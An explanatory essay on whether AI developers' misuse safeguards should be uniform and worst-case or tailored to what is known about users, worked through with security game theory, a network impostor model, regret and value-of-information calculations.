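# Worst-case or type-tailored safeguards against AI misuse: when it pays to know the threat

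## What are worst-case and type-tailored safeguards?

Misuse safeguards are the measures a developer takes to keep an AI model from helping people do harm. A worst-case safeguard applies equally to every user and is strict enough for the most harmful actor the developer considers possible. A type-tailored safeguard varies in strictness with what the developer knows about the user. Worst-case safeguards need no information about users, but they obstruct many people who mean no harm. Type-tailored safeguards let most of those people work, but the developer has to gather the information, and some users will lie. Game theorists have studied the same choice in defending networks against attack. In a 2020 result, worst-case defence does almost as well as possible against weak adversaries but much worse against moderately strong ones, which is a reason to ask when the information is worth gathering.

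Suppose a user gives a model the code of a web server and asks it to find a flaw that would let an outsider in, then write a short program proving that the flaw is real. The user might be a penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its systems before somebody else does and who needs to show the client proof. The same request might come from a fraudster who wants to copy a shop's customer records and sell them, or a saboteur who wants to shut down the water utility that runs the code. A request that is harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why is called a dual-use request. OpenAI used nearly this example when it announced a pilot to give defenders its most capable models first, saying that "find vulnerabilities in my code" may be the start of responsible patching or of an attack.

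If the model refuses everyone, it gives the saboteur no help but also blocks the tester's legitimate request, which is called a false refusal. To help only the tester, the developer needs information that the request does not contain.

### Grounds for calling a risk controlled

Both approaches appear in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for deciding whether a model with dangerous capabilities is safe enough to release. OpenAI commits to considering every plausible known way a malicious user could use the model to cause severe harm, and to addressing each with at least one of three claims. Robustness is the claim that malicious users cannot get the model's help, for instance because it refuses and its refusals withstand jailbreaks (prompts written to bypass a model's training). Usage monitoring is the claim that, if the model does help, automated systems and human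 reviewers will catch the user before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. Trust-based access is the claim that the people OpenAI gives access to will not use the model for severe harm.

Worst-case safeguards rely on robustness. If nobody can extract the dangerous help, it doesn't matter who is asking. Type-tailored safeguards rely on trust-based access, which depends entirely on who is asking. Usage monitoring falls between the two, because the developer watches all users in the same way to learn which are dangerous, then treats those users differently.

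Under the framework, a single claim can be enough for a given route to harm, but in practice OpenAI layers claims. It wrote in December 2025 that in cybersecurity it could not rely on either restricting knowledge or vetted access alone. The framework may soon change. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company was preparing another version in August 2026, though in September it still applied the existing thresholds to its new model, Astra.

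Under the framework, severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The fraudster with the stolen customer records falls far below that threshold, and OpenAI leaves such cases to its other safety measures. So the framework's worst case is a very ambitious saboteur. A developer that set a lower threshold would have to consider more kinds of misuse actor, and they would differ more from one another.

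### The main kinds of safeguard

Four kinds do most of the work:

- In trained refusal, the developer trains the model itself to decline harmful requests.
- Classifiers, often smaller models, screen requests and answers and block those that look harmful.
- Account monitoring follows a user's behaviour across conversations, passes suspicious cases to human reviewers and can end in a ban.
- Identity checks ask users who they are and what they work on, and a verification programme relaxes the model's safeguards for those who pass.

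GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey of what developers do, adds the filtering of training data to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. This is about as pure as a worst-case safeguard gets, because the model cannot share what it never learned with anyone, whether a saboteur or a vetted researcher.

A safeguard is type-tailored if its strictness varies with the user, whatever the technique, so most of the other safeguards can serve either approach. Even refusal, which looks like a worst-case measure, can be stricter for some people than for others. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model that refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts the company assesses as higher risk. Classifiers can work the same way. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, a 2025 paper, proposes a system that first sorts the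 model's answer into a risk category and then checks whether the user holds the verification for that category. The attraction, according to the paper, is that an institutional affiliation is hard to fabricate, whereas anyone can claim to be a penetration tester.

None of these safeguards is fully reliable. On OpenAI's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals alone still failed to stop about one attempt in twelve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says more generally that there is little evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses, and that developers differ widely in how much they disclose.

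### Developer and misuse actor as players in a game

Game theory models this choice as a game between a defender, here the developer, and an attacker, here the misuse actor. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one of them. The attacker's payoffs need not be the opposite of the defender's. For example, a terrorist group may care about an attack's cost or propaganda value, which may matter little to the people defending the target.

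An attacker's type covers everything the defender does not know about the attacker. *An Efficient Heuristic Approach for Security Against Multiple Adversaries* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2007) models a guard who patrols a set of houses and a robber who picks one to rob. The robber's type determines the robber's possible actions and payoffs. One robber may mind getting caught less than another, or value the goods in each house differently. The robber knows their own type, but the guard has only a prior belief, a probability for each type, which the guard might infer from past burglaries. A game in which players have types and hold beliefs about the types they cannot see is called a Bayesian game. For an AI developer, the prior is an estimate of what share of the people sending a given request are testers, fraudsters or saboteurs.

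The order of play matters too. In a Stackelberg game the defender moves first and commits to a strategy, and the attacker observes it and responds. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) gives a small example in which commitment helps the defender a good deal. The defender chooses between *a* and *b*, and the attacker between *c* and *d*. Against *c*, the defender gets 1 from *a* and 0 from *b*; against *d*, it gets 3 from *a* and 2 from *b*. Since *a* is always better by one point, a defender who moves at the same time as the attacker plays *a*. The attacker's best response is *c*, so the defender gets 1. If the defender instead visibly commits to tossing a coin between *a* and *b*, the attacker's payoffs make *c* and *d* equally good for it, and by the usual convention it then picks the one that is better for the defender, which is *d*. The commitment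 raises the defender's average to 2.5, even though it plays the inferior move half the time.

A developer that releases a model is in roughly this position, since a misuse actor can see the model's refusals and probe them for as long as the account lasts. But two features of the patrol games carry over badly. First, guards gain from being unpredictable, whereas a user can just ask again if a model refuses at random. Second, attackers may not see everything. Korzhyk and colleagues consider undercover officers, whom an attacker cannot observe, and a developer's analysis of stored conversations is hidden in much the same way. They prove that in a large class of security games the defender doesn't need to know whether the attacker can observe its strategy, because the best strategy to commit to is also a best response when the attacker sees nothing. The proof fails once an attacker can hit several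 targets at the same time, and a misuse actor with a dozen accounts can do something very similar.

To choose the best commitment, the defender must predict the attacker's response, which requires knowing what the attacker wants. The attacker only needs to see what the defender has done. This is why knowledge of attacker types is valuable, and also why a defender might prefer a security strategy, or maximin choice, which is the option whose worst possible outcome is best. Finding that option requires no prior over attacker types and no view about what any attacker wants.

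Maximin, which makes the defender's own worst outcome as good as possible, is easy to confuse with minimizing the attacker's gains. Korzhyk and colleagues describe a defender with one guard and three targets, all equally attractive to the attacker, where the defender gains different amounts from a capture at each. To minimize the attacker's gains, the guard should spend a third of the time at each target. Under maximin, the guard should instead divide the time into shares of 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. The two aims always lead to the same strategy if the attacker's gain is exactly the defender's loss. That is nearly true of a saboteur, but not of a fraudster, who would be happy to get the money without damaging anything.

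### A choice between two defences

In this example, a developer must set one policy for requests like the one about the server code. It can refuse them all, or answer them and monitor accounts. It knows that one of its users is a misuse actor, either a fraudster or a saboteur. The illustrative payoffs below are the developer's. They include both harm and lost legitimate work, after each attacker has responded to the policy as well as it can.

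| Defence | Against a fraudster | Against a saboteur | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Answer and monitor | −1 | −10 | −10 |

Refusal stops both attackers but also blocks work by testers and other honest users, a loss of 4. Monitoring works well against the fraudster, who needs many victims and so leaves a trail, but poorly against the saboteur, who may need only one good answer. The maximin choice is to refuse everyone, because the worst payoff from refusal is −4, compared with −10 from monitoring.

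If the developer believes there is a 90% chance that the actor is a fraudster and a 10% chance that it is a saboteur, refusing still yields −4, but monitoring yields 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−10) = −1.9, which is 2.1 points better. Let *u(d, t)* be the payoff of defence *d* against type *t*. The maximin developer picks the *d* with the highest minimum of *u(d, t)* over all types. A developer with a prior picks the *d* with the highest average payoff, weighting each type by its probability. In this example, the two rules disagree whenever the chance of a saboteur is below one in three.

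Regret is the payoff a choice loses compared with the best choice for the type the developer actually faced. Refusing everyone has a regret of 3 against the fraudster, because monitoring would have paid off by 3 more, and zero against the saboteur. Monitoring has a regret of zero against the fraudster and 6 against the saboteur. A developer that could tell the two apart would refuse the saboteur and monitor the fraudster, with zero regret in both cases. Type-tailored safeguards are meant to achieve this. A developer acting on a prior, by contrast, still applies one policy to everybody, chosen to suit the likely mix of types.

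The one-in-three threshold depends heavily on how bad the worst case is. If the harm from sabotage under monitoring is 1,000 instead of 10, the developer should refuse everyone once the chance of a saboteur exceeds about one in 333. Nobody can estimate a probability that small with much confidence, and a modest error would reverse the decision. This is the best argument for worst-case safeguards against harms as large as those OpenAI's framework covers, but it is much weaker for fraud.

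### Intent and capability

A robber's type in the patrol game covers both what the robber can do and what the robber wants. For AI misuse, it helps to separate capability from intent, because a developer can be sure of one and ignorant of the other. The fraudster and the saboteur differ in intent. Two saboteurs with the same target may differ in capability, with one able to turn a fragment of an answer into a working attack while the other needs help with every step.

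OpenAI's thresholds for biological weapons differ in the user's capability but assume the same intent. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known threats. It reaches "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a dangerous new threat. Robustness also depends on the attacker's capability, and one test OpenAI suggests for it is how often hired attackers succeed with a given amount of resources. A worst-case safeguard therefore still depends on a guess about how skilled and well funded the worst attackers could be.

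Evidence that settles one question, intent or skill, may do little to settle the other, or may even make the user look more dangerous. Proof that a user works in computer security is some evidence of good intent but much better evidence of skill, and a skilled user who turns out to be hostile is the one the developer would least like to have admitted. Stronger models reduce the skill an attacker needs, except the skill of getting past the safeguards, so the developer's uncertainty shifts towards what the user wants. For example, OpenAI found that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can discover unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without anyone directing it along the way.

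## When is a worst-case defence nearly optimal?

A defender may know how strong an attacker is without knowing what the attacker wants. *Exploiting an Adversary's Intentions in Graphical Coordination Games* (Collins and Brown, 2020) calculates how much such a defender loses by assuming the worst. The loss is small against weak attackers, which act alike whether they want maximum damage or something narrower. It grows once attackers are strong enough for their aims to change what they do. The model concerns networks in general, such as unmanned vehicles that coordinate with one another or consumers who copy their friends. It is small enough to check by hand, which is worth doing because one of the three theorems supports less than Collins and Brown conclude from it.

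### Agents, impostors and the tipping point

Every agent in the network chooses between two conventions, *x* and *y*, which might be two messaging apps. For each edge, or link between two agents, both agents receive 1 + α if they both choose *x*, 1 if they both choose *y*, and nothing if they differ. An agent that chooses *y* also loses a small amount *p*, whatever its neighbours do. So *x* is the better convention, but an agent whose neighbours all use *y* will be reluctant to switch alone. The defender, whom Collins and Brown call the operator, wants to maximize welfare, the sum of all the agents' payoffs.

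In a network of 200 agents and 100 edges, with α = 0.5 and *p* = 0.3, welfare is 300 if everyone chooses *x*, because each edge gives 1.5 to the agent at each end. If everyone chooses *y*, each edge gives 1 to the agent at each end and every agent loses 0.3, so welfare is 140. These figures are calculated from Collins and Brown's formulas, because their plots use other parameter values.

The adversary has *k* impostors. Each attaches to one agent and poses as a neighbour who always chooses *y*, which gives that agent an extra payoff of 1 for choosing *y* too. Several impostors can attach to the same agent. The extra payoffs influence the agents' choices, but the operator doesn't count them as welfare.

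The agents update their choices over time by a rule called log-linear learning. *Security Against Impersonation Attacks in Distributed Systems* (Brown, Borowski and Marden, 2017) introduced the impostors and described the rule in detail. At each step, one agent, picked at random, reconsiders its choice. It usually takes the option with the higher payoff given what its neighbours are doing, but occasionally takes the other one. These mistakes let a group escape from a poor convention that no member would abandon alone. In the long run, if mistakes are rare enough, the group spends nearly all its time in the state with the highest potential. The network's potential is the sum of the payoffs on its edges, with each edge counted once rather than once per end, minus *p* for every agent on *y*, plus 1 for every impostor attached to an agent on *y*.

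Collins and Brown apply this score to one component at a time. A component is a group of agents who are linked to one another, directly or through others, and to nobody outside. They assume that all the agents in a component settle on the same choice. A component *c* with *m<sub>c</sub>* edges and *n<sub>c</sub>* agents has a potential of *m<sub>c</sub>*(1 + α) if it settles on *x*. If it settles on *y* with *k<sub>c</sub>* impostors attached, its potential is *m<sub>c</sub>* − *n<sub>c</sub>p* + *k<sub>c</sub>*. The component flips to *y* once the second number is at least as large as the first, so the adversary needs

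*k\*(c)* = ⌈*m<sub>c</sub>*α + *n<sub>c</sub>p*⌉

impostors, where the brackets mean rounding up. In the example, a pair of agents joined by one edge needs 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, which rounds up to 2. An agent with no neighbours needs 0.3, which rounds up to 1. Adding either edges or agents makes a component harder to flip.

### Two aims and three networks

The malicious type wants to minimise welfare. The advertiser type wants as many agents as possible on *y* and does not care how this affects welfare. Collins and Brown's examples of an advertiser are a marketing manager for a competing product and a political rival. Both types have the same *k* impostors, so they differ in intent, not capability.

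As in the patrol games, the defender, here the operator, commits first. It has a fixed number of edges and chooses which agents they connect. The adversary then places its impostors where they best serve its own goal.

Most of the argument relies on three designs. LINE joins as many agents as possible into one long chain. COMPLETE packs all the edges into the smallest possible cluster. SPARSE uses each edge to make a separate pair. In the example, the COMPLETE cluster needs 15 agents, because 14 agents can have at most 91 edges between them, while 15 can have up to 105.

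| Design | Structure | Impostors needed to flip it | Welfare lost if it flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | A chain of 101 agents; 99 agents alone | 81 for the chain | 130.3 |
| COMPLETE | A cluster of 15 agents; 185 agents alone | 55 for the cluster | 104.5 |
| SPARSE | 100 pairs; nobody alone | 2 for each pair | 1.6 for each pair |

The lone agents serve as decoys against an advertiser. They have no neighbours to agree with, so the operator loses only 0.3 points of welfare when one moves to *y*, but an advertiser values that agent as much as one in the middle of the cluster. The decoys don't work against a malicious adversary, which does 0.3 points of damage with an impostor attached to a lone agent but an average of 1.9 points with each of the 55 impostors needed to flip the cluster. Collins and Brown prove that the operator always loses more welfare per impostor from a component with edges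 than from a lone agent, so the operator should always prefer to lose the lone agents.

### How many impostors each type needs

For each type, Collins and Brown calculate a threshold below which the operator can find a network whose connected agents all stay on *x*. With *m* edges and 2*m* agents, the threshold for a malicious adversary is ⌈*m*α + *mp* + *p*⌉, or 81 in the example.

A malicious adversary flips a component with edges as soon as it has enough resources to flip the easiest one. The operator therefore wants to make the easiest one as hard to flip as possible, which means putting all the edges in a single component. It also wants that component to contain many agents, because each adds *p* to the resources needed to flip it. A component with *m* edges can contain at most *m* + 1 agents, and LINE reaches this maximum.

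The threshold for an advertiser is 2*m* − 2*d* + ⌈*m*α + *dp*⌉, where *d* is the number of agents in the smallest possible cluster. In the example this is 200 − 30 + 55 = 225. The operator's reasoning reverses here, since an advertiser wants to win many agents and the operator should make it use many impostors to win few. COMPLETE does this well, because flipping the cluster takes 55 impostors and wins only 15 agents, while the same impostors could win 55 lone agents. The advertiser therefore takes the lone agents first, and with 185 impostors it has all of them. A few more impostors aren't enough to flip the cluster, and moving others from the lone agents would lose more agents than it gained. With 225 impostors, the advertiser can put 55 on the cluster and 170 on lone agents. This wins 185 agents, as many as taking only the lone agents, so attacking the part of the network that matters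 no longer leaves it worse off.

The formula holds if the operator can build a component that takes more impostors to flip than it has agents, as the 15-agent cluster does. If the operator cannot, an advertiser will target connected agents as readily as a malicious adversary does, and the thresholds are equal.

### Why caution is cheap against the weak

Below the malicious threshold, an adversary of either type has too few impostors to attack LINE's chain. Its only option is to attach each impostor to a different lone agent, which lowers the operator's welfare by 0.3 points per impostor. With 50 impostors, welfare is 300 − 15 = 285 for both types.

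An operator who was sure of facing an advertiser might still do better with a network other than LINE, but Collins and Brown's second theorem limits how much better. The only way to improve on LINE is to leave fewer agents alone, which the operator can do by cutting the chain into several shorter ones. Each extra chain takes in one more agent and can save at most *p*. But shorter chains are easier to flip. If there are more than about √*m* chains, at least one has fewer than about √*m* edges, and an advertiser with that many impostors will flip it. Either way, the possible saving is of the order of √*m*, while total welfare grows in proportion to *m*. The regret of the worst-case choice, as a share of welfare, is therefore of order 1/√*m* and shrinks as the network grows.

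The proof also shows that with 100 edges, no network beats LINE against an advertiser by more than 2.7 points. LINE yields at least 276 points throughout the weak range, so the regret is below 1%. With 10,000 edges and the same α and *p*, it is below 0.1%. Against a malicious adversary, LINE is within 2*p* of the best possible network, or 0.6 points here.

### What caution costs a moderately strong defender's opponent

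With 81 impostors, a malicious adversary has enough for LINE's chain, and welfare under LINE drops from 276 to 169.7. The worst-case choice is now SPARSE, where the operator loses welfare gradually, at 1.6 points for every two impostors.

Suppose the adversary has 100 impostors. Against SPARSE, a malicious adversary flips 50 pairs, does 80 points of damage and leaves the operator with 220. Against COMPLETE, it would use 55 impostors on the cluster and 45 on lone agents, do 118 points of damage and leave 182. Against LINE, it would leave 164. Choosing SPARSE over COMPLETE reduces the damage from a malicious adversary by 38 points.

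### What caution costs the operator

The same choice leads to large regret if the opponent turns out to be an advertiser. SPARSE has no lone agents to distract an advertiser, so the advertiser also flips 50 pairs and the operator again gets 220. Under COMPLETE, the advertiser would have attached all 100 impostors to lone agents, at 0.3 points each, and left the operator with 270. The regret is 50 points, or about 23% of the 220 that the mistaken choice yields, which is the baseline Collins and Brown use.

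The table gives the operator's welfare at several strengths. Welfare doesn't depend on the type under LINE or SPARSE at any strength shown, so only COMPLETE needs a column for each type.

| Impostors | LINE | SPARSE | COMPLETE, malicious | COMPLETE, advertiser | Worst-case choice | Regret against an advertiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 285 | 260 | 285 | 285 | LINE (ties with COMPLETE) | 0 |
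| 80 | 276 | 236 | 188 | 276 | LINE | 0 |
| 81 | 169.7 | 236 | 187.7 | 275.7 | SPARSE | 39.7 |
| 100 | 164 | 220 | 182 | 270 | SPARSE | 50 |
| 150 | 149 | 180 | 167 | 255 | SPARSE | 75 |
| 177 | 140.9 | 159.2 | 158.9 | 246.9 | SPARSE | 87.7 |
| 178 | 140.6 | 157.6 | 158.6 | 246.6 | COMPLETE | 0 |
| 200 | 140 | 140 | 152 | 244.5 | COMPLETE | 0 |

An adversary is weak, in this example, if it has up to 80 impostors. From 81 to 177 it is moderately strong, and the regret of the worst-case choice climbs by about half a point with each impostor. From 178 it is strong, and the regret vanishes again. (At 176, SPARSE and COMPLETE tie at 159.2 against a malicious adversary. SPARSE is ahead by 0.3 at 177, because the odd impostor can't flip a pair.)

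The regret vanishes for both weak and strong adversaries, but for different reasons. A weak adversary does the same thing whatever it wants. With 178 to 224 impostors, the types behave very differently, but the operator should build COMPLETE against both. A malicious adversary of that strength can flip nearly every pair in SPARSE, so the operator may as well give up the cluster and let the adversary use up its remaining impostors on the lone agents. An operator that knew the type could better predict the damage, but should still build COMPLETE. From 225 impostors, an advertiser also attacks the cluster, and the types behave alike again.

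Maximin is least attractive in the row for 177 impostors, where it selects SPARSE over COMPLETE. That choice guarantees the operator 0.3 points more if the adversary is malicious, but leaves it 87.7 points worse off if the adversary is an advertiser.

An operator that cannot learn the adversary's type can minimise its largest regret instead of using maximin. Ma, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Sensor Allocation against Attackers with Uncertain Intentions*, do this when placing a limited number of intrusion detectors in a network that several types of attacker with different goals might enter. They note that such solutions are often less conservative than standard worst-case ones. In the example with 100 impostors, COMPLETE is the best choice under this rule because its largest regret is 38 points, against a malicious adversary, compared with 50 for SPARSE and 106 for LINE. The rule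 needs no more information than maximin, so some of the loss from assuming the worst comes from the decision rule and could be avoided even if nobody could identify the adversary.

### The gap in the third theorem

Collins and Brown's third theorem covers strengths between the two thresholds. It states that the best welfare the operator can get against an advertiser exceeds the best it can get against a malicious adversary by at least

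⌊*k*/3⌋(2α + 2*p*) − *kp*,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 100 impostors in the example, this comes to 22.8 points.

The proof combines two estimates. Against an advertiser, COMPLETE loses at most *p* per impostor, because only lone agents flip. Collins and Brown argue that no network can do better against a malicious adversary than an idealized version of SPARSE in which it takes three impostors to flip each pair. Three is the most that flipping a pair can require, and the network loses 2α + 2*p* for each flipped pair. In the example, two impostors are enough to flip a pair, so the true difference, 270 − 220 = 50, is larger than the theorem guarantees.

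This equals the regret at 100 impostors only because SPARSE yields 220 against both types. Regret compares two designs against the same adversary, while the theorem compares the best design against one adversary with the best design against another. Part of the theorem's gap exists because a malicious adversary does more harm than an advertiser of equal strength. With 200 impostors, the operator gets 244.5 from COMPLETE against an advertiser and 152 against a malicious adversary, a gap of 92.5 points, yet the regret among the three designs is zero.

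The gap is never smaller than the regret, because the worst-case design does at least as well against an advertiser as against the malicious adversary it was built for. The regret may therefore be large, small or zero even when the gap is guaranteed to be large. Collins and Brown write that against moderately powerful adversaries security strategies are "always far from optimal", but their theorem doesn't establish this. The worked example supports a narrower but still substantial claim, that the regret is large for strengths from 81 to 177.

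How far the range of positive regret extends depends on the parameters. If α + 2*p* is greater than 2, each pair in SPARSE takes three impostors to flip, and Collins and Brown find that SPARSE stays the best of the three designs against a malicious adversary of any strength. With α = 0.9 and *p* = 0.6, for example, the regret is positive from 151 impostors to 268, just below the advertiser's threshold, and there is no range of strong adversaries in which the worst-case choice is also right for an advertiser.

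Regret in the strong range is exactly zero partly because the operator has only three designs to choose from. Against an advertiser with 200 impostors, an operator free to choose any design could spread the 100 edges over a looser cluster of 29 agents. This would leave only 171 agents unconnected, and the cluster would still not be worth attacking. Welfare would be 248.7, which is 4.2 points more than under COMPLETE. Building COMPLETE would then involve some regret, though this particular improvement is small compared with the 87.7 points at stake with 177 impostors.

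### Assumptions behind the numbers

Collins and Brown assume exactly twice as many agents as edges. That ratio lets SPARSE put every agent in a pair and gives COMPLETE its many decoys. If the example had 101 agents and 100 edges, LINE could still connect everyone and the malicious threshold would stay at 81. But COMPLETE would leave only 86 agents alone instead of 185, and an advertiser would turn to the cluster at 126 impostors instead of 225. The range in which the two types behave differently would be less than a third as wide.

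The decoys also depend on the advertiser valuing all agents equally. A real advertiser might well prefer people with many friends, and a political rival might want particular districts. Either would have a reason to attack the cluster early. The model has only two adversary types, so it cannot show how well COMPLETE would do against aims between them.

A more serious problem is the assumption that each component settles on one choice. In LINE, an adversary therefore has to flip all 101 agents in the chain or none of them. If part of the chain could flip, 50 impostors placed along one end could keep 61 agents on *y*, by Collins and Brown's formula for the potential. Welfare under LINE would then be at most 218.7 against either type, instead of 285. SPARSE would still yield 260, since its pairs are too small to divide. The second theorem relies on the long chain being the best defence against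 a weak adversary, which would no longer be true.

Partial flips do occur in closely related models. Paarporn, Canty and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Complex and Informed Adversarial Behavior in Graphical Coordination Games*, study agents arranged in a ring, without the cost *p*. They calculate how many impostors it takes to hold a stretch of the ring on *y* while the agents on either side remain on *x*. They find that an adversary who knows the network does the most damage by creating alternating stretches of *x* and *y*. Of the rings they consider, those in which each agent has only two neighbours are the most vulnerable to adversaries who don't know the network. LINE is almost exactly such a ring, cut open at one point.

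Collins and Brown defend the assumption in a footnote. They suggest imagining an adversary that keeps randomly changing which agents within a component its impostors influence, so that every part of the component is under equal pressure. But Brown and colleagues had already analysed an adversary of this kind, and found that the number of impostors affects how quickly it succeeds, not whether it eventually does. On a ring without the cost *p*, even one randomly moving impostor will eventually bring every agent to *y* if α is below 0.5, while even nearly as many impostors as agents will fail if α is above 0.5. This result is hard to reconcile with a threshold that rises with the size of the component, and Collins and Brown leave the details to future work.

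The calculations assume an adversary that sees the whole network, which makes it more dangerous, but must place its impostors once and leave them there, which makes it less so. Brown and colleagues show how much this restriction matters. On a ring of 100 agents with α = 0.5 and no cost *p*, an adversary with fixed impostors needs more than 50 of them to bring everyone to *y*, while one that can move its impostors in response to the agents' choices needs only two. An operator that judged an adversary's strength by its number of impostors would therefore badly underestimate the one that can move them.

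These are also long-run results, and a real operator may be working over a shorter period. In simulations by Brown and colleagues on a ring of ten agents, a single randomly moving impostor took nearly a hundred times longer to bring every agent to *y* with α = 0.6 than with α = 0.4. A defence that is certain to fail eventually may be good enough if the operator can intervene before it does.

The operator in this model can defend only by choosing the shape of the network. Paarporn, Alizadeh and Marden (2019), in *A risk-security tradeoff in graphical coordination games*, keep the agents and their conventions but let the operator exaggerate the benefit of *x* in the rule the agents follow. A broad attack attaches one impostor to every agent, while a focused attack permanently commits some agents to a convention. Suppose the true advantage of *x* is 0.5. Without exaggeration, a focused attack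 causes no loss of efficiency, but a broad attack can destroy two thirds of it on the most vulnerable network. If the operator inflates the advantage to just over 1.5, broad attacks become harmless, but a focused attack can destroy about 40%, because agents now stay with *x* even when their neighbours are stuck on *y*. So the difficulty of defending well against two kinds of adversary at once does not depend on choosing a network or on the advertiser's weakness for decoys.

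Finally, Collins and Brown's operator knows *k*. An operator who doesn't can lose more by misjudging the adversary's strength than by misjudging its intent. Suppose the adversary is certainly malicious and has either 80 or 81 impostors. LINE yields 276 points against 80 impostors and 169.7 against 81, a drop of 106.3 for one extra impostor. SPARSE yields 236 in both cases. *A Stackelberg Model for Hybridization in Cryptography* (Kouam, Rass and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem for an organization choosing encryption methods. The organization rarely knows its attackers' budgets, which differ vastly between a criminal group and a state. The paper's solution is the mix of methods that minimizes the largest regret over the possible budgets. Under the same rule, the operator would build SPARSE, giving up 40 points if there are 80 impostors to avoid giving up 66.3 if there are 81.

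## How is the value of knowing the adversary's type calculated?

An operator that builds SPARSE against 100 impostors gives up 50 points if the adversary is an advertiser and nothing if it is malicious. The value of knowing the type beforehand depends on how likely the operator thinks each type is. The expected value of perfect information is the average payoff of a defender who will learn the type before choosing, minus the average payoff of one who must choose now. No evidence about the type is worth more than this to a defender who cares about average payoffs. In *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021) set out the method for public health, where it helps to decide which studies are worth their cost.

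### The calculation for 100 impostors

Let *q* be the probability that the adversary is an advertiser. SPARSE yields 220 points against either type, while COMPLETE averages 270*q* + 182(1 − *q*), or 182 + 88*q*. LINE does worse than both. SPARSE and COMPLETE have equal averages when 88*q* = 38, so the break-even prior is about 0.43. The operator should build SPARSE if *q* is below that value and COMPLETE if it is above.

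An operator that will learn the type first can build COMPLETE against an advertiser and SPARSE against a malicious adversary, for an average of 270*q* + 220(1 − *q*). Subtracting the better of the two uninformed averages gives

value of perfect information = the smaller of 50*q* and 38(1 − *q*).

Each term is the probability of a mistake multiplied by the resulting loss. An operator that would otherwise build SPARSE is mistaken only if the adversary is an advertiser, so it loses 50 points with probability *q*. One that would otherwise build COMPLETE is mistaken only if the adversary is malicious, so it loses 38 points with probability 1 − *q*. The value of knowing the type is 5 points at *q* = 0.1, peaks at 21.6 at the break-even prior and falls to 3.8 at *q* = 0.9. It is zero at *q* = 0 and *q* = 1, where the operator is already certain of the type.

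*Deceptive Path Planning* (2025) models a defender who doesn't know an approaching attacker's type, and expresses the same loss as a share of the payoff with complete information. By that measure, the loss here peaks at about 9%.

An operator that always builds SPARSE would gain more from learning the type than one that acts on its prior. At *q* = 0.9, the first operator would gain 45 points on average, but 41.2 of those points come from switching to COMPLETE, which it could have done without learning the type.

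### Why large regret doesn't make information valuable

Information has value only if it can change the decision. Jackson and colleagues illustrate this with a policy that would halve air pollution from transport. A government would adopt it only if it expected the policy to prevent more than 500 strokes a year. The best estimate is 375, so the government would reject the policy, but the plausible range runs from about 120 to 800. Better data could be valuable because they might raise the estimate above 500. If no plausible figure exceeded 500, more data would have no value for this decision.

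The network example passes the same test only at some strengths. The table shows how much each design loses against the adversary type it suits less well, and the maximum value of perfect information across all priors.

| Impostors | Regret of SPARSE against an advertiser | Regret of COMPLETE against a malicious adversary | Break-even prior | Highest value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
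| 81 | 39.7 | 48.3 | 0.55 | 21.8 |
| 88 | 44 | 44 | 0.50 | 22 |
| 100 | 50 | 38 | 0.43 | 21.6 |
| 150 | 75 | 13 | 0.15 | 11.1 |
| 177 | 87.7 | 0.3 | 0.003 | 0.3 |

When there are 80 or fewer impostors, or 178 or more, one of the three designs is best against both types, so knowing the adversary's type has no value, even if the two types behave very differently.

In the row for 177 impostors, the regret of the worst-case choice is at its largest, yet learning the type is worth at most 0.3 points. COMPLETE loses so little against a malicious adversary that the operator should build it unless it is more than 99.6% sure of facing one. Collins and Brown's finding that a worst-case design can be far from optimal is therefore a reason to reconsider the design, but not necessarily to investigate the adversary. Investigation is worthwhile when the wrong design would lose many points against either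 type and the operator is unsure which type it faces.

### Tests that are sometimes wrong

Real evidence about an adversary is imperfect. Jackson and colleagues call the value of a particular imperfect study the expected value of sample information, and subtract the study's cost to see whether it is worth doing.

Suppose a test identifies each type correctly 80% of the time and *q* is at the break-even prior of 0.43. The operator builds COMPLETE if the result is "advertiser" and SPARSE if it is "malicious". The test correctly identifies an advertiser with probability 0.35 (0.8 × 0.43), and the operator then gains 50 points over SPARSE. It mistakes a malicious adversary for an advertiser with probability 0.11 (0.2 × 0.57), and the operator then loses 38 points. The average gain is 17.3 − 4.3, or about 13 points. This is 60% of the value of perfect information, because a test that is right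 half the time is worth nothing here and 80% accuracy is 60% of the way from 50% to 100%.

The 80% test is useful only if the prior *q* is near the break-even value of 0.43, between about 0.16 and 0.75. At *q* = 0.1, a result of "advertiser" raises the probability of an advertiser to 0.31. This is still below 0.43, so the operator should build SPARSE whatever the result. The test is therefore worth zero at this prior, although perfect information would be worth 5 points.

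An operator that acts on every test result can do worse than one with no test. At *q* = 0.1, about 69% of the adversaries that the test labels as advertisers are malicious, and building COMPLETE against a malicious adversary loses 38 points. On average, the operator ends up 2.8 points worse off than if it had ignored the test. The opposite error, building SPARSE against an advertiser, loses 50 points compared with the best choice, but an operator that would have built SPARSE without the test is no worse off.

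The kind of error a test makes can therefore matter as much as its error rate. A test that never mistakes a malicious adversary for an advertiser but recognizes only 60% of advertisers is worth 13 points at the break-even prior, the same as the 80% test. It is still worth 3 points at *q* = 0.1, because a result of "advertiser" is rare but always right. A test with the opposite errors, which recognizes every advertiser but mistakes 40% of malicious adversaries for advertisers, is worth nothing at *q* = 0.1. It is the more useful of the two at *q* = 0.9, where the operator would build COMPLETE by default and needs a reliable warning that the adversary is malicious. All these figures assume that the adversary cannot fool the test.

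### Learning strength or learning intent

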